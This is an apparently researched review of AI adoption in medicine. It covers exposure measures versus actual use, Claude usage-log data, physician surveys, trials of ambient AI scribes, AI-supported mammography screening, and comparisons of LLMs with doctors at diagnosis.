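The scores may also pick out computer work in general rather than AI use, the objection that Rai raised about cognitive work. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested this on 5,762 workers. Workers at the upper quartile of exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI than workers at the lower quartile. The gap fell to 15 points after the analysis accounted for workers' use of three other workplace technologies. About a third of the apparent effect of AI exposure therefore came from a wider tendency to work with software.

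### Why equal exposure can lead to unequal use

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link in Germany. In a representative 2024 employee survey, linked to information about the workers and their workplaces, exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations. Part of the gap with the American results could come from timing. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compared an exposure score with the 2024 rounds of the US survey and also found a weak link, a rank correlation of 0.28 across 333 occupations (1 would mean identical rankings). Each occupation had few respondents, which weakens any correlation. Early use may also have depended on curiosity and employers' rules, and come to follow exposure more closely as AI spread.

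Lindenlaub and colleagues explain the German gap with comparative advantage. An exposure score measures whether AI is good at a task. An employer cares whether AI is good at the task for its cost, compared with what the current worker produces for their wage. Their model predicts adoption when

AI productivity ÷ cost of using AI > worker productivity ÷ wage

Suppose a practice is considering software that drafts referral letters for €8 each, including the licence, set-up and checking. A medical secretary who earns €20 an hour and writes four letters an hour costs €5 a letter. A doctor who earns €80 an hour and writes five costs €16 a letter. The practice should use the software for the doctor's letters but not the secretary's, although the task and its exposure score are the same. If privacy rules required a system that cost €18 a letter, the practice would use it for neither.

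The example is invented, but it fits the American finding that medical secretaries use much less AI than their exposure scores predict. Low pay doesn't always make a worker cheaper than the software, though, because someone who is slow at a task may still cost more per letter.

To apply the model, Lindenlaub and colleagues estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay, convert exposure scores into AI productivity, and infer the cost of using AI for each task from who has adopted it. The resulting index explains almost 60% of the variation between occupations and differs substantially from the exposure-only model for about 30% of workers.

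The 60% should be read with caution because the costs come from the same adoption data that the index then explains. If almost no German doctor uses AI to prescribe, the method assigns a high cost to using AI for prescribing, and the index then predicts that few doctors will do it. The circularity is only partial because occupations that share a task also share its cost, so the model can't fit each occupation separately. A proper test would estimate the costs from some occupations and predict adoption in the others, or estimate them from 2024 data and predict adoption in 2026. The paper's abstract mentions no such test. The 14% and the 60% are not quite comparable, since exposure scores use no adoption data.

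In *The Directions of Technical Change*, Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) present a theoretical model of professional work in which using AI takes up the worker's own time, spent instructing it and checking its output. A tool that takes longer to check than the work takes to do is therefore not worth using, however accurate it is. They prove that workers adopt AI only if an hour of supervising it yields more than an hour of doing the same work by hand, but that this absolute advantage does not guarantee adoption.

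A hypothetical tool drafts a visit note and its billing codes together. Writing the note by hand takes ten minutes, assigning the codes takes six, and checking the tool's draft of both takes twelve. The tool has an absolute advantage because twelve minutes is less than sixteen. But a doctor whose clinic employs coders needs only the note, so using the tool would take twelve minutes instead of ten.

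In the model, a worker may also choose to use a tool for only part of the work. When a tool is almost worth using, a small improvement in capability brings in many new users. Low use in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of low use in 2028, particularly for tasks where checking the tool's output currently takes almost as long as doing the work.

### Observed exposure: counting use in Claude's logs

Surveys depend on what people notice and remember, so some researchers use records from AI companies instead. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a study for Anthropic, combined such records with the 2023 ratings into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it is feasible for an LLM under the rubric, alone or with added software, and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. An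 occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

A hypothetical records clerk spends 50% of the week entering codes, 30% answering queries and 20% training colleagues. If Claude's users automate the code entry, use Claude as an assistant for the queries and never use it for the training, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%.

Although 97% of observed Claude use falls on tasks rated feasible, people don't use Claude for most of those tasks. In computer and mathematical occupations, the most heavily covered group, 94% of tasks are rated feasible and Claude covers 33%. About 30% of workers have no coverage.

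One medical task shows a gap between exposure and use. The rubric rates "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Massenkoff and McCrory, who give this example, think the rating is right and suggest legal constraints, software requirements and human checking as general reasons for such gaps. The US survey also found that AI use in prescribing is rare. But Anthropic's logs cover only Claude, and in a Utah pilot another company's AI renews prescriptions.

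Some medical work does rank near the top. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) lists medical record specialists at 66.7%, just below data entry keyers at 67.1% and customer service representatives at 70.1%. These figures measure task coverage, not the share of workers who use AI. In the US survey, only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers said they used generative AI at work. Both results can be true because a task counts as covered once enough people somewhere use Claude for it, and a company may automate customer queries without its remaining staff using a chatbot.

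Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of extra coverage, a link they call slight. The 2023 ratings alone showed no link. The slight link is limited support for observed exposure because the projections are forecasts, not outcomes, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends.

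The measure counts only tasks already rated feasible, so it can't provide an independent check on those ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure that combines feasibility with platform use, and does not treat that measure as evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

### Whose work do the logs record?

The most serious objection to platform data is that they partly measure who uses one company's product. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared each occupation's share of Claude conversations with its share of US jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of jobs but 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations.

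Yin and Ogut then recalculated observed exposure, weighting each occupation by its share of the workforce instead of its share of Claude's users. With the original weights, projected job growth was 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure. With the new weights, it was 0.38 points lower, so about 45% of the link with official projections had come from the make-up of Claude's user base.

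The choice of data also affects estimates of AI's effect on employment. Yin and Ogut ran the same employment analysis with ten platform-based measures, and the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. With data from Claude's consumer version, more exposed occupations lost employment. With data from its business customers, the estimate was positive but not distinguishable from zero. Exposure rankings also changed over time. Between the first and last releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart, 41.8% of occupations changed quartile, partly because new products brought in new users.

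After weighting by the workforce, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The weighting corrects for differences in who happens to subscribe to Claude, but it also removes some of the real difference in AI use between programmers and cashiers. This suits Yin and Ogut's aim of estimating what AI could do in each occupation. It is less suited to studying adoption, for which a survey that includes non-users is a better source. None of the platform measures they tested had a rank correlation above 0.41 with the US survey of workers.

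In a survey of Claude users in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than their occupation's observed exposure suggested. Claude usage logs may therefore miss part of what AI can do even for people who use Claude, though people who chose to use Claude may be more optimistic about it than their colleagues.

A second weakness of platform data, particularly for medicine, is that the software that sorts conversations into O*NET tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that it assigns too many conversations to generic activities. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data fall under editing written materials, while only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A doctor who asks a chatbot to tidy up a referral letter could therefore appear in the data as an editor.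 A patient who asks what a blood test means could also appear as a doctor, because O*NET lists explaining test results as a doctor's task.

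## Which clinical tasks has AI taken on first?

American doctors took up AI for reading and paperwork sooner than for diagnosis. The fullest evidence on the order of adoption comes from the AMA, which surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. It listed 17 uses of AI and asked which the physicians "currently incorporate" into their practice. The table lists seven of these uses with their ratings under the 2023 time-saving rubric. E1 means that a chatbot alone could halve the time for a task, and E2 means that it would need extra software to do so.

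| Use of AI | Physicians in 2024 | Physicians in 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | E2 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | E2 |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% | E2 |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | E2 |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | E2 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | E1 |
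| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | E2 |

Singulariki publishes the diagnosis rating for family doctors, and the rating for visit notes follows from that occupation's totals. The other five come from applying the rubric's wording to the AMA's descriptions. For example, chart summaries are E2 because a patient's chart is usually longer than the rubric's 2,000-word limit.

The AMA reports that over 80% of physicians use AI at work, double the share in 2023. The exact figure, 81%, includes the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offers. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so the fair comparison is the share who named at least one use, which rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, a little less than double.

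### Where the ratings fit the ranking

The ratings correctly identify all seven uses as ones AI can help with, but this is an easy test, because the AMA listed only uses for which AI products exist or are emerging. The ratings are much worse at predicting the order of adoption. Six of the uses have the same rating, yet physician adoption of them ranges from 17% to 39%. Translation, the only use rated E1, should have come first, but it came sixth and grew the least. One likely reason is that every doctor writes notes, while many seldom see a patient who speaks another language. The rubric accounts for how much time AI could save on a task, but not how often the task comes up.

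The order has also changed quickly. In 2024 visit notes and discharge instructions led, and research summaries were fourth. Research summaries now rank first, probably because a doctor can ask a chatbot about current guidelines without entering patient data or waiting for the hospital to buy software. In the AMA's survey, 71% of respondents worried about privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provides. More than three-quarters already used AI at least once a week in their private lives, so many had a tool they were used to.

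Part of this mismatch arises because the rubric assumes that an LLM lacks recent facts, which puts research summaries in E2. Chatbots now search the web, so a rater in 2026 would probably choose E1, giving the most common use the highest rating. Chart summaries would stay in E2 because the software still has to connect to the patient's record. E2 therefore combines a lack of web search, which AI companies have since fixed for everyone, with a lack of access to patient records, which each hospital has to fix for itself.

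### Why diagnosis trails paperwork

The AMA's respondents expected AI to bring the greatest benefits in diagnostic ability and work efficiency, but fewer were adopting it for diagnosis than for paperwork or research. Among those who considered each task relevant to their practice, 45% already used AI for assistive diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026, compared with 61% for visit notes and 70% for research summaries.

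Some of the gap comes from how much effort it takes to check the AI's output. A doctor who has just seen a patient can compare a draft note with her memory of the conversation. To check a suggested diagnosis properly, she has to weigh the symptoms and test results herself, which is most of the work of diagnosing. In the model by Koren and colleagues, a tool whose output takes this much work to check is not worth using even when it is usually right. Trials of diagnostic accuracy can show whether the advice is good, but a busy doctor also needs to be able to check it quickly.

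Diagnosis also offers less time to save than documentation, because doctors form much of a diagnosis while talking to and examining the patient. Rotenstein and colleagues cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Mistakes in diagnosis matter more too, because a wrong diagnosis can lead directly to the wrong treatment. Physicians rank clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would encourage them to adopt AI.

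The survey's categories may explain some of the gap. A doctor puzzled by a rash might ask a chatbot for the current guidelines on similar rashes, then tick "summaries of research" though she was trying to reach a diagnosis. The 17% therefore probably understates how often AI contributes to a diagnosis. The diagnosis category may also include image-reading software that is older than LLMs, which the rubric does not cover.

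### How ambient scribes work and how far they have spread

Writing visit notes is the use with the most clinical evidence, because hospitals have tested ambient scribes in ordinary practice. With the patient's permission, the clinician records the consultation with an app, often on a phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and an LLM drafts a medical note from it, keeping material such as the history, findings and plan and leaving out the small talk. The clinician edits the draft and signs it. Few patients object; in a trial at the University of Wisconsin, 22 patients declined, fewer than one in a thousand.

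*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) measured the adoption of AI scribes in 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records. By June 2025, 1,744 of them (62.6%) had adopted one. After adjustment for other hospital characteristics, adoption was 70.2% among non-profit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones. Adoption was also higher in cities and where staff had heavier workloads (73.1% in the top quarter of hospitals by workload, against 61.7% in the bottom quarter).

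The 62.6% figure is generous because it includes hospitals that were still installing the software and counts a hospital as an adopter if any part of its health system was one. Epic hospitals are only 42.4% of all US hospitals, so the 1,744 adopters make up about 27% of the national total. Hospitals with other record systems may also have scribes, but this method could not detect them.

A hospital that buys an AI scribe does not necessarily give it to every clinician. In the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues, the share of clinicians with access ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham to 64% at Yale New Haven. This helps explain the gap between the 62.6% of Epic hospitals and the 28% of physicians who told the AMA they use AI for notes, charts or billing codes.

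### What happened to documentation time

Two randomised trials provide the best evidence on AI scribes. In one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months from November 2024. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds among physicians using Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved roughly 23 seconds a note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes a day.

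The physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If the whole 9.5% reduction came from those visits, the scribe cut the time spent on them by about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295), short of the rubric's 50% threshold.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the Wisconsin trial, which gave an AI scribe called Abridge to 66 clinicians in three waves. The order was random, and those still waiting were the comparison group. The clinicians used Abridge for a median of 71% of their notes, and their documentation time fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. All of them had said beforehand that they were willing to use the software, and all saw at least 20 patients a week, so the saving would probably be smaller across a whole workforce.

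Results from outside the United States are similar. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had trained observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital, with and without a scribe the hospital had built, whereas most American studies rely on timestamps in the record software, which may not match the time people take to write. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but consultation length and total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the visit, up from 70% without the scribe.

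Emergency doctors have been slower to use scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes a study of 8,740 visits to an academic emergency department. Doctors used a scribe in 11.2% of visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Documentation took 28% less time with the scribe, but doctors tended to use it for less urgent patients who did not need an interpreter, so some of the difference may reflect simpler cases.

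| Study | How much clinicians used the scribe | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (simulation) | Every scribe visit | −69% |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 29.5% of visits | −9.5% |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX | 33.5% of visits | −1.7%, not significant |
| Afshar and Baumann | 71% of notes | −20 minutes per eight-hour day |
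| Rotenstein and colleagues | Mixed; 577 of 1,809 used it for at least half their notes | −16 minutes per eight scheduled hours (−10%) |
| Tan and Heng | Every scribe visit | −15% |
| *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, one department | Every scribe visit | −28% |

Only the simulation showed AI scribes cutting note-writing time by at least half. The clinic studies did not show savings that large, yet note-writing is among the most widely adopted uses of AI in medicine. The E2 rating predicted adoption correctly, but the time savings it was based on have mostly not appeared in clinics.

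### Why the savings are small

Uneven use partly explains the gap between these results and the simulation's. In the five-centre study, clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their notes saved 27.3 minutes per eight scheduled hours, against 9.8 for the rest. But 27.3 minutes is only about a sixth of the time these heavy users had been spending on documentation, so even if everyone used a scribe that often, the results would not come close to the simulation's.

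Notes also took less time to write than in the simulation, which compared the scribe with manual documentation. Before the Wisconsin trial, 85% of the clinicians already used templates, which fill in the standard parts of a note. A clinician who writes a note in four and a half minutes can save little time with a scribe, because she still has to read and correct its draft.

Reading and correcting the draft takes time. Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a quality improvement study in which clinicians with scribes spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes, which other clinicians then have to read.

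Finally, clinicians spend some of the saved time on other work. In the five-centre study, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, but total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes (3%), and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time to check earlier notes, answer patients' messages or deal with test results.

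Clinicians used little of the time saved by AI scribes for extra appointments. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week and half-hour visits would save 48 minutes of documentation a week, and the 0.49 additional visits in the study would take up about 15 of those minutes. None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, so an employer that did might convert more of the saved time into visits.

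### Why hospitals adopted scribes anyway

Many clinicians feel better with a scribe even when it saves them little time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians at six health systems and found that the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study compared clinicians' answers before and after and had no control group, but the randomised trials found similar benefits. At Wisconsin, the share with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. At UCLA, physicians with DAX reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload than the control group, although DAX did not measurably reduce their documentation time.

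Scribes seem to help mainly by making the work less tiring. A doctor who does not have to memorise the conversation or type during it can concentrate on the patient. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-centre study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are unlikely to fully account for the changes in burnout. Expectation may also explain some of the improvement, since everyone in these trials knew whether they had the software. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, pooled two studies of mental demand and found a large average reduction, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero.

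AI scribes can also save money by replacing people. Some doctors already had human scribes, who listen to the visit in person or remotely and write the note. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended Abridge to 556 clinicians, and the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The software did not necessarily save those doctors time. In one emergency department in the *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. The exposure score for "writing notes" is assigned to the doctor, but in these cases AI took over the scribe's job.

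Better billing may be another reason to adopt AI-drafted notes. Professional coders at Wisconsin rated how well notes supported the billed diagnoses, and AI-drafted notes averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for human-written notes. In the five-centre study, the extra income from visits was small, at about $167 a month per clinician.

### Nurse practitioners and office staff

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients in many American clinics, appear to gain more from AI scribes than doctors do. In the five-centre study, they saved 27.6 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13.3 for attending physicians. They also delivered 1.94 more visits a week, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.24 for the physicians. They had spent more time on documentation beforehand. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson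 Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that at this Philadelphia-based health system, they saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians.

These results may not carry over to nurses on hospital wards. Ward nurses record vital signs, medication and observations throughout a shift, and much of that information never comes up in a conversation that software could record. Their work also includes more of the physical tasks rated E0. Few of the practical nurses surveyed by Bick and colleagues used generative AI.

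The best evidence about office staff comes from their employers. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey by the market research firm Eliciting Insights of executives at 120 US health systems.

| Use of AI | Health systems using it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clinical note-taking | 68% |
| Medical coding | 36% |
| Draft replies to patients' texts | 36% |
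| Predicting which claims insurers will deny | 25% |
| Administrative chatbots | 25% |
| Drafting technical appeals to insurers | 21% |
| Drafting clinical appeals to insurers | 19% |

The exposure ratings incorrectly predict the order in which hospitals adopted AI. According to Anthropic, the 2023 ratings class 90% of the tasks in office and administrative occupations as feasible for an LLM, which suggests that clerical work would be automated early. Hospitals instead bought note-taking software for their most expensive staff first, and far fewer bought tools for coding or appeals. This fits the comparative-advantage model of Lindenlaub and colleagues. Hospital executives also reported slow implementation and hesitant staff.

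### How far to trust what doctors and executives report

The AMA's percentages come from physicians' own reports, which the AMA did not check against what their employers had installed. Participation was voluntary, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. Comparisons between years are also imperfect because only the 2026 figures include people who finished just part of the questionnaire, and the list of uses grew from 15 to 17. These changes could partly explain increases of four or five points, such as those for translation and diagnosis, but the 26-point rise in research summaries is too large for them to explain.

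Surveys about the effects of AI scribes can be biased because clinicians who dislike the software may stop answering. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that about 30% of users in a Mass General Brigham pilot responded after 42 days and 22% after 84 days, while 11% responded in a pilot at Emory. The Wisconsin trial obtained 99.7% of its survey responses, so its findings on exhaustion are much more reliable than the pilots'.

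The AMA's question also does not measure how often physicians use AI, so someone who drafts one note a month with it counts the same as someone who drafts every note that way. If the 28% who use AI for documentation did so in a third of their visits, roughly the rate in the trial by Lukac and colleagues, AI would be drafting about 9% of physicians' notes. At Wisconsin, where the health system trained its clinicians and kept extending the software after the trial, AI drafted 64% of the notes for which the scribe could be used.

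## How well does AI diagnose, alone and with a doctor?

Only 17% of the physicians in the AMA's survey use AI to help with diagnosis, but poor accuracy is probably not the main reason. On written cases, LLMs now name the right diagnosis more often than generalist doctors. In breast screening, one radiologist with AI finds at least as many cancers as two without it. There is less evidence that a doctor with an LLM diagnoses better than the LLM alone, and very little evidence on how either performs with the patient in the room.

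### Why diagnosis suits AI

Much of the information doctors use to make a diagnosis is already stored digitally in hospitals, including scans, heart traces, blood results and notes. Hospitals also keep many past cases with the doctor's diagnosis, which developers can use as training examples. A biopsy or the later course of the illness often shows whether the diagnosis was right.

Researchers can test a diagnostic AI on old cases without risk to anyone. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) tested a commercial AI system on 272,008 Danish mammograms (breast X-rays) that radiologists had read years earlier. The researchers knew whether each woman had a biopsy-confirmed cancer or had gone 24 months without one. The first radiologist to read each scan had caught 63.7% of the cancers, and two radiologists, with arbitration when they disagreed, had caught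 73.9%.

The right answer is less clear in other areas of medicine. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain. The 94 most common diagnoses covered half of the visits, and the most common one, at 7.4%, was "chest pain". An AI that gave that diagnosis for those visits would be marked correct without explaining the pain. The diagnosis counted as correct is also usually the treating doctors' own conclusion, so the test can't reveal cases in which the AI was right and the doctors were wrong.

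### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists in Germany read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

The strongest test of AI in this work is MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared 53,043 women whose scans went through an AI system with 52,872 whose scans went to two radiologists as usual. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

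| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial aimed to show that AI support does not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference, about 82 women against 93 without AI, could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

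The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found a total of 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), considers a real benefit more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

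The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from the German PRAIM study, which observed more than 460,000 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for more tests (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). Of the women they called back, 17.9% had cancer, compared with 14.9% without AI. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain, but the increase is close to the one in the Swedish trial.

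Both studies tested AI together with radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, also tested AI alone. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). The margins of error overlap, so the radiologist's contribution is uncertain, but it appears positive and small.

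A screening programme could also let AI clear the low-risk scans and send only the rest to a radiologist. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that simulated this on 30,724 past examinations. Radiologists would have read about 70% fewer scans, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers it originally found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists would use the time saved. Vara, a German company, already has clearance for an autonomous mammogram reader.

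Comparisons outside the clinic can exaggerate AI's lead. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review that compared AI with radiologists. In experiments where radiologists read a set of test scans, AI had an area under the curve of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. This measure is the probability that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. When researchers instead compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made during actual screening, the two performed about equally. Radiologists may read less carefully, or just differently, when no patient depends on the result.

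### Language models on emergency cases

Most tests of LLMs as diagnosticians have used written cases, often from journals or exams. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) also used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced physicians were given the text in each patient's record at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to identify the source, one chose "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

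| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At arrival, o1's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one or something very close for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The sample is small, and two physicians can't represent the profession. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview, an early version of the model, was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that nobody should miss. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the journal version dropped "Superhuman" from the title.

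OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so these results understate what LLMs could do by the time they appeared in *Science*.

### What models of 2026 can do

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested four LLMs available in 2026, a commercial product called Doctorina, and eight physicians (five specialists and three doctors in training). They invented 150 primary-care cases in Polish and had each participant question a simulated patient.

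| Participant | First diagnosis correct | Treatment plan rated poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 26.3% |

Most of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Doctorina, which is a good reason to doubt its first place. They had less reason to favour the other four models, which all beat the physicians on the first diagnosis too. On a looser measure that also accepted the reference answer's alternative diagnoses, the physicians scored 85.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6-sol (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%). The physicians' wrong answers were therefore often reasonable.

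Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) produced a wider gap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes software that simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, uses the answers to choose tests, and revises its hypotheses after each result. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in the October study in *Science*, MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On 325 emergency admissions it scored 80.3%, compared with 46.8%. The emergency result is the better guide to ordinary work, because the journal chooses puzzling cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist.

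The chest-pain benchmark by Wu and colleagues is harder. The model starts with what staff knew when the patient arrived and must request each examination or test, at a price. Wu and colleagues tested ten models on 400 of the visits. The best was right about half the time, and the models missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that need immediate treatment, such as heart attacks and torn aortas. These were fairly small open-weight models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better. The newer models could exceed the accuracy of physicians on the same 400 cases, so the low accuracy partly reflects how hard the cases are.

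In this test, Qwen3.8-27B had the highest diagnostic score and the cheapest investigations, at a median of $105 per patient, but it missed 30.2% of the urgent diagnoses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 24.5%, and its investigations cost a median of $374. A hospital that chose a model by its average accuracy could end up with one that misses more urgent diagnoses, such as heart attacks.

LLMs also seem to do worse early in a case, when there is little information. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms) and stronger at the final diagnosis. This is compatible with o1's large lead over doctors at arrival in the Boston study, because doctors also find that stage hardest.

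### Giving doctors the AI's advice

The first well-known trial of doctors diagnosing with an LLM found almost no improvement, even though the LLM alone did better than the doctors. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 generalist physicians six written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues report that the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those with only conventional resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

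One suggested explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot. About a third of them had never used generative AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same cases with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The AI and the clinician each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answer first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the analysis. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

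Some of the second group's improvement could come from reviewing the case twice, since no group reviewed it twice without AI. But the group that saw the AI's analysis first also did better, so the advice itself probably helped. The gains were largest on the cases that clinicians would otherwise have handled worst.

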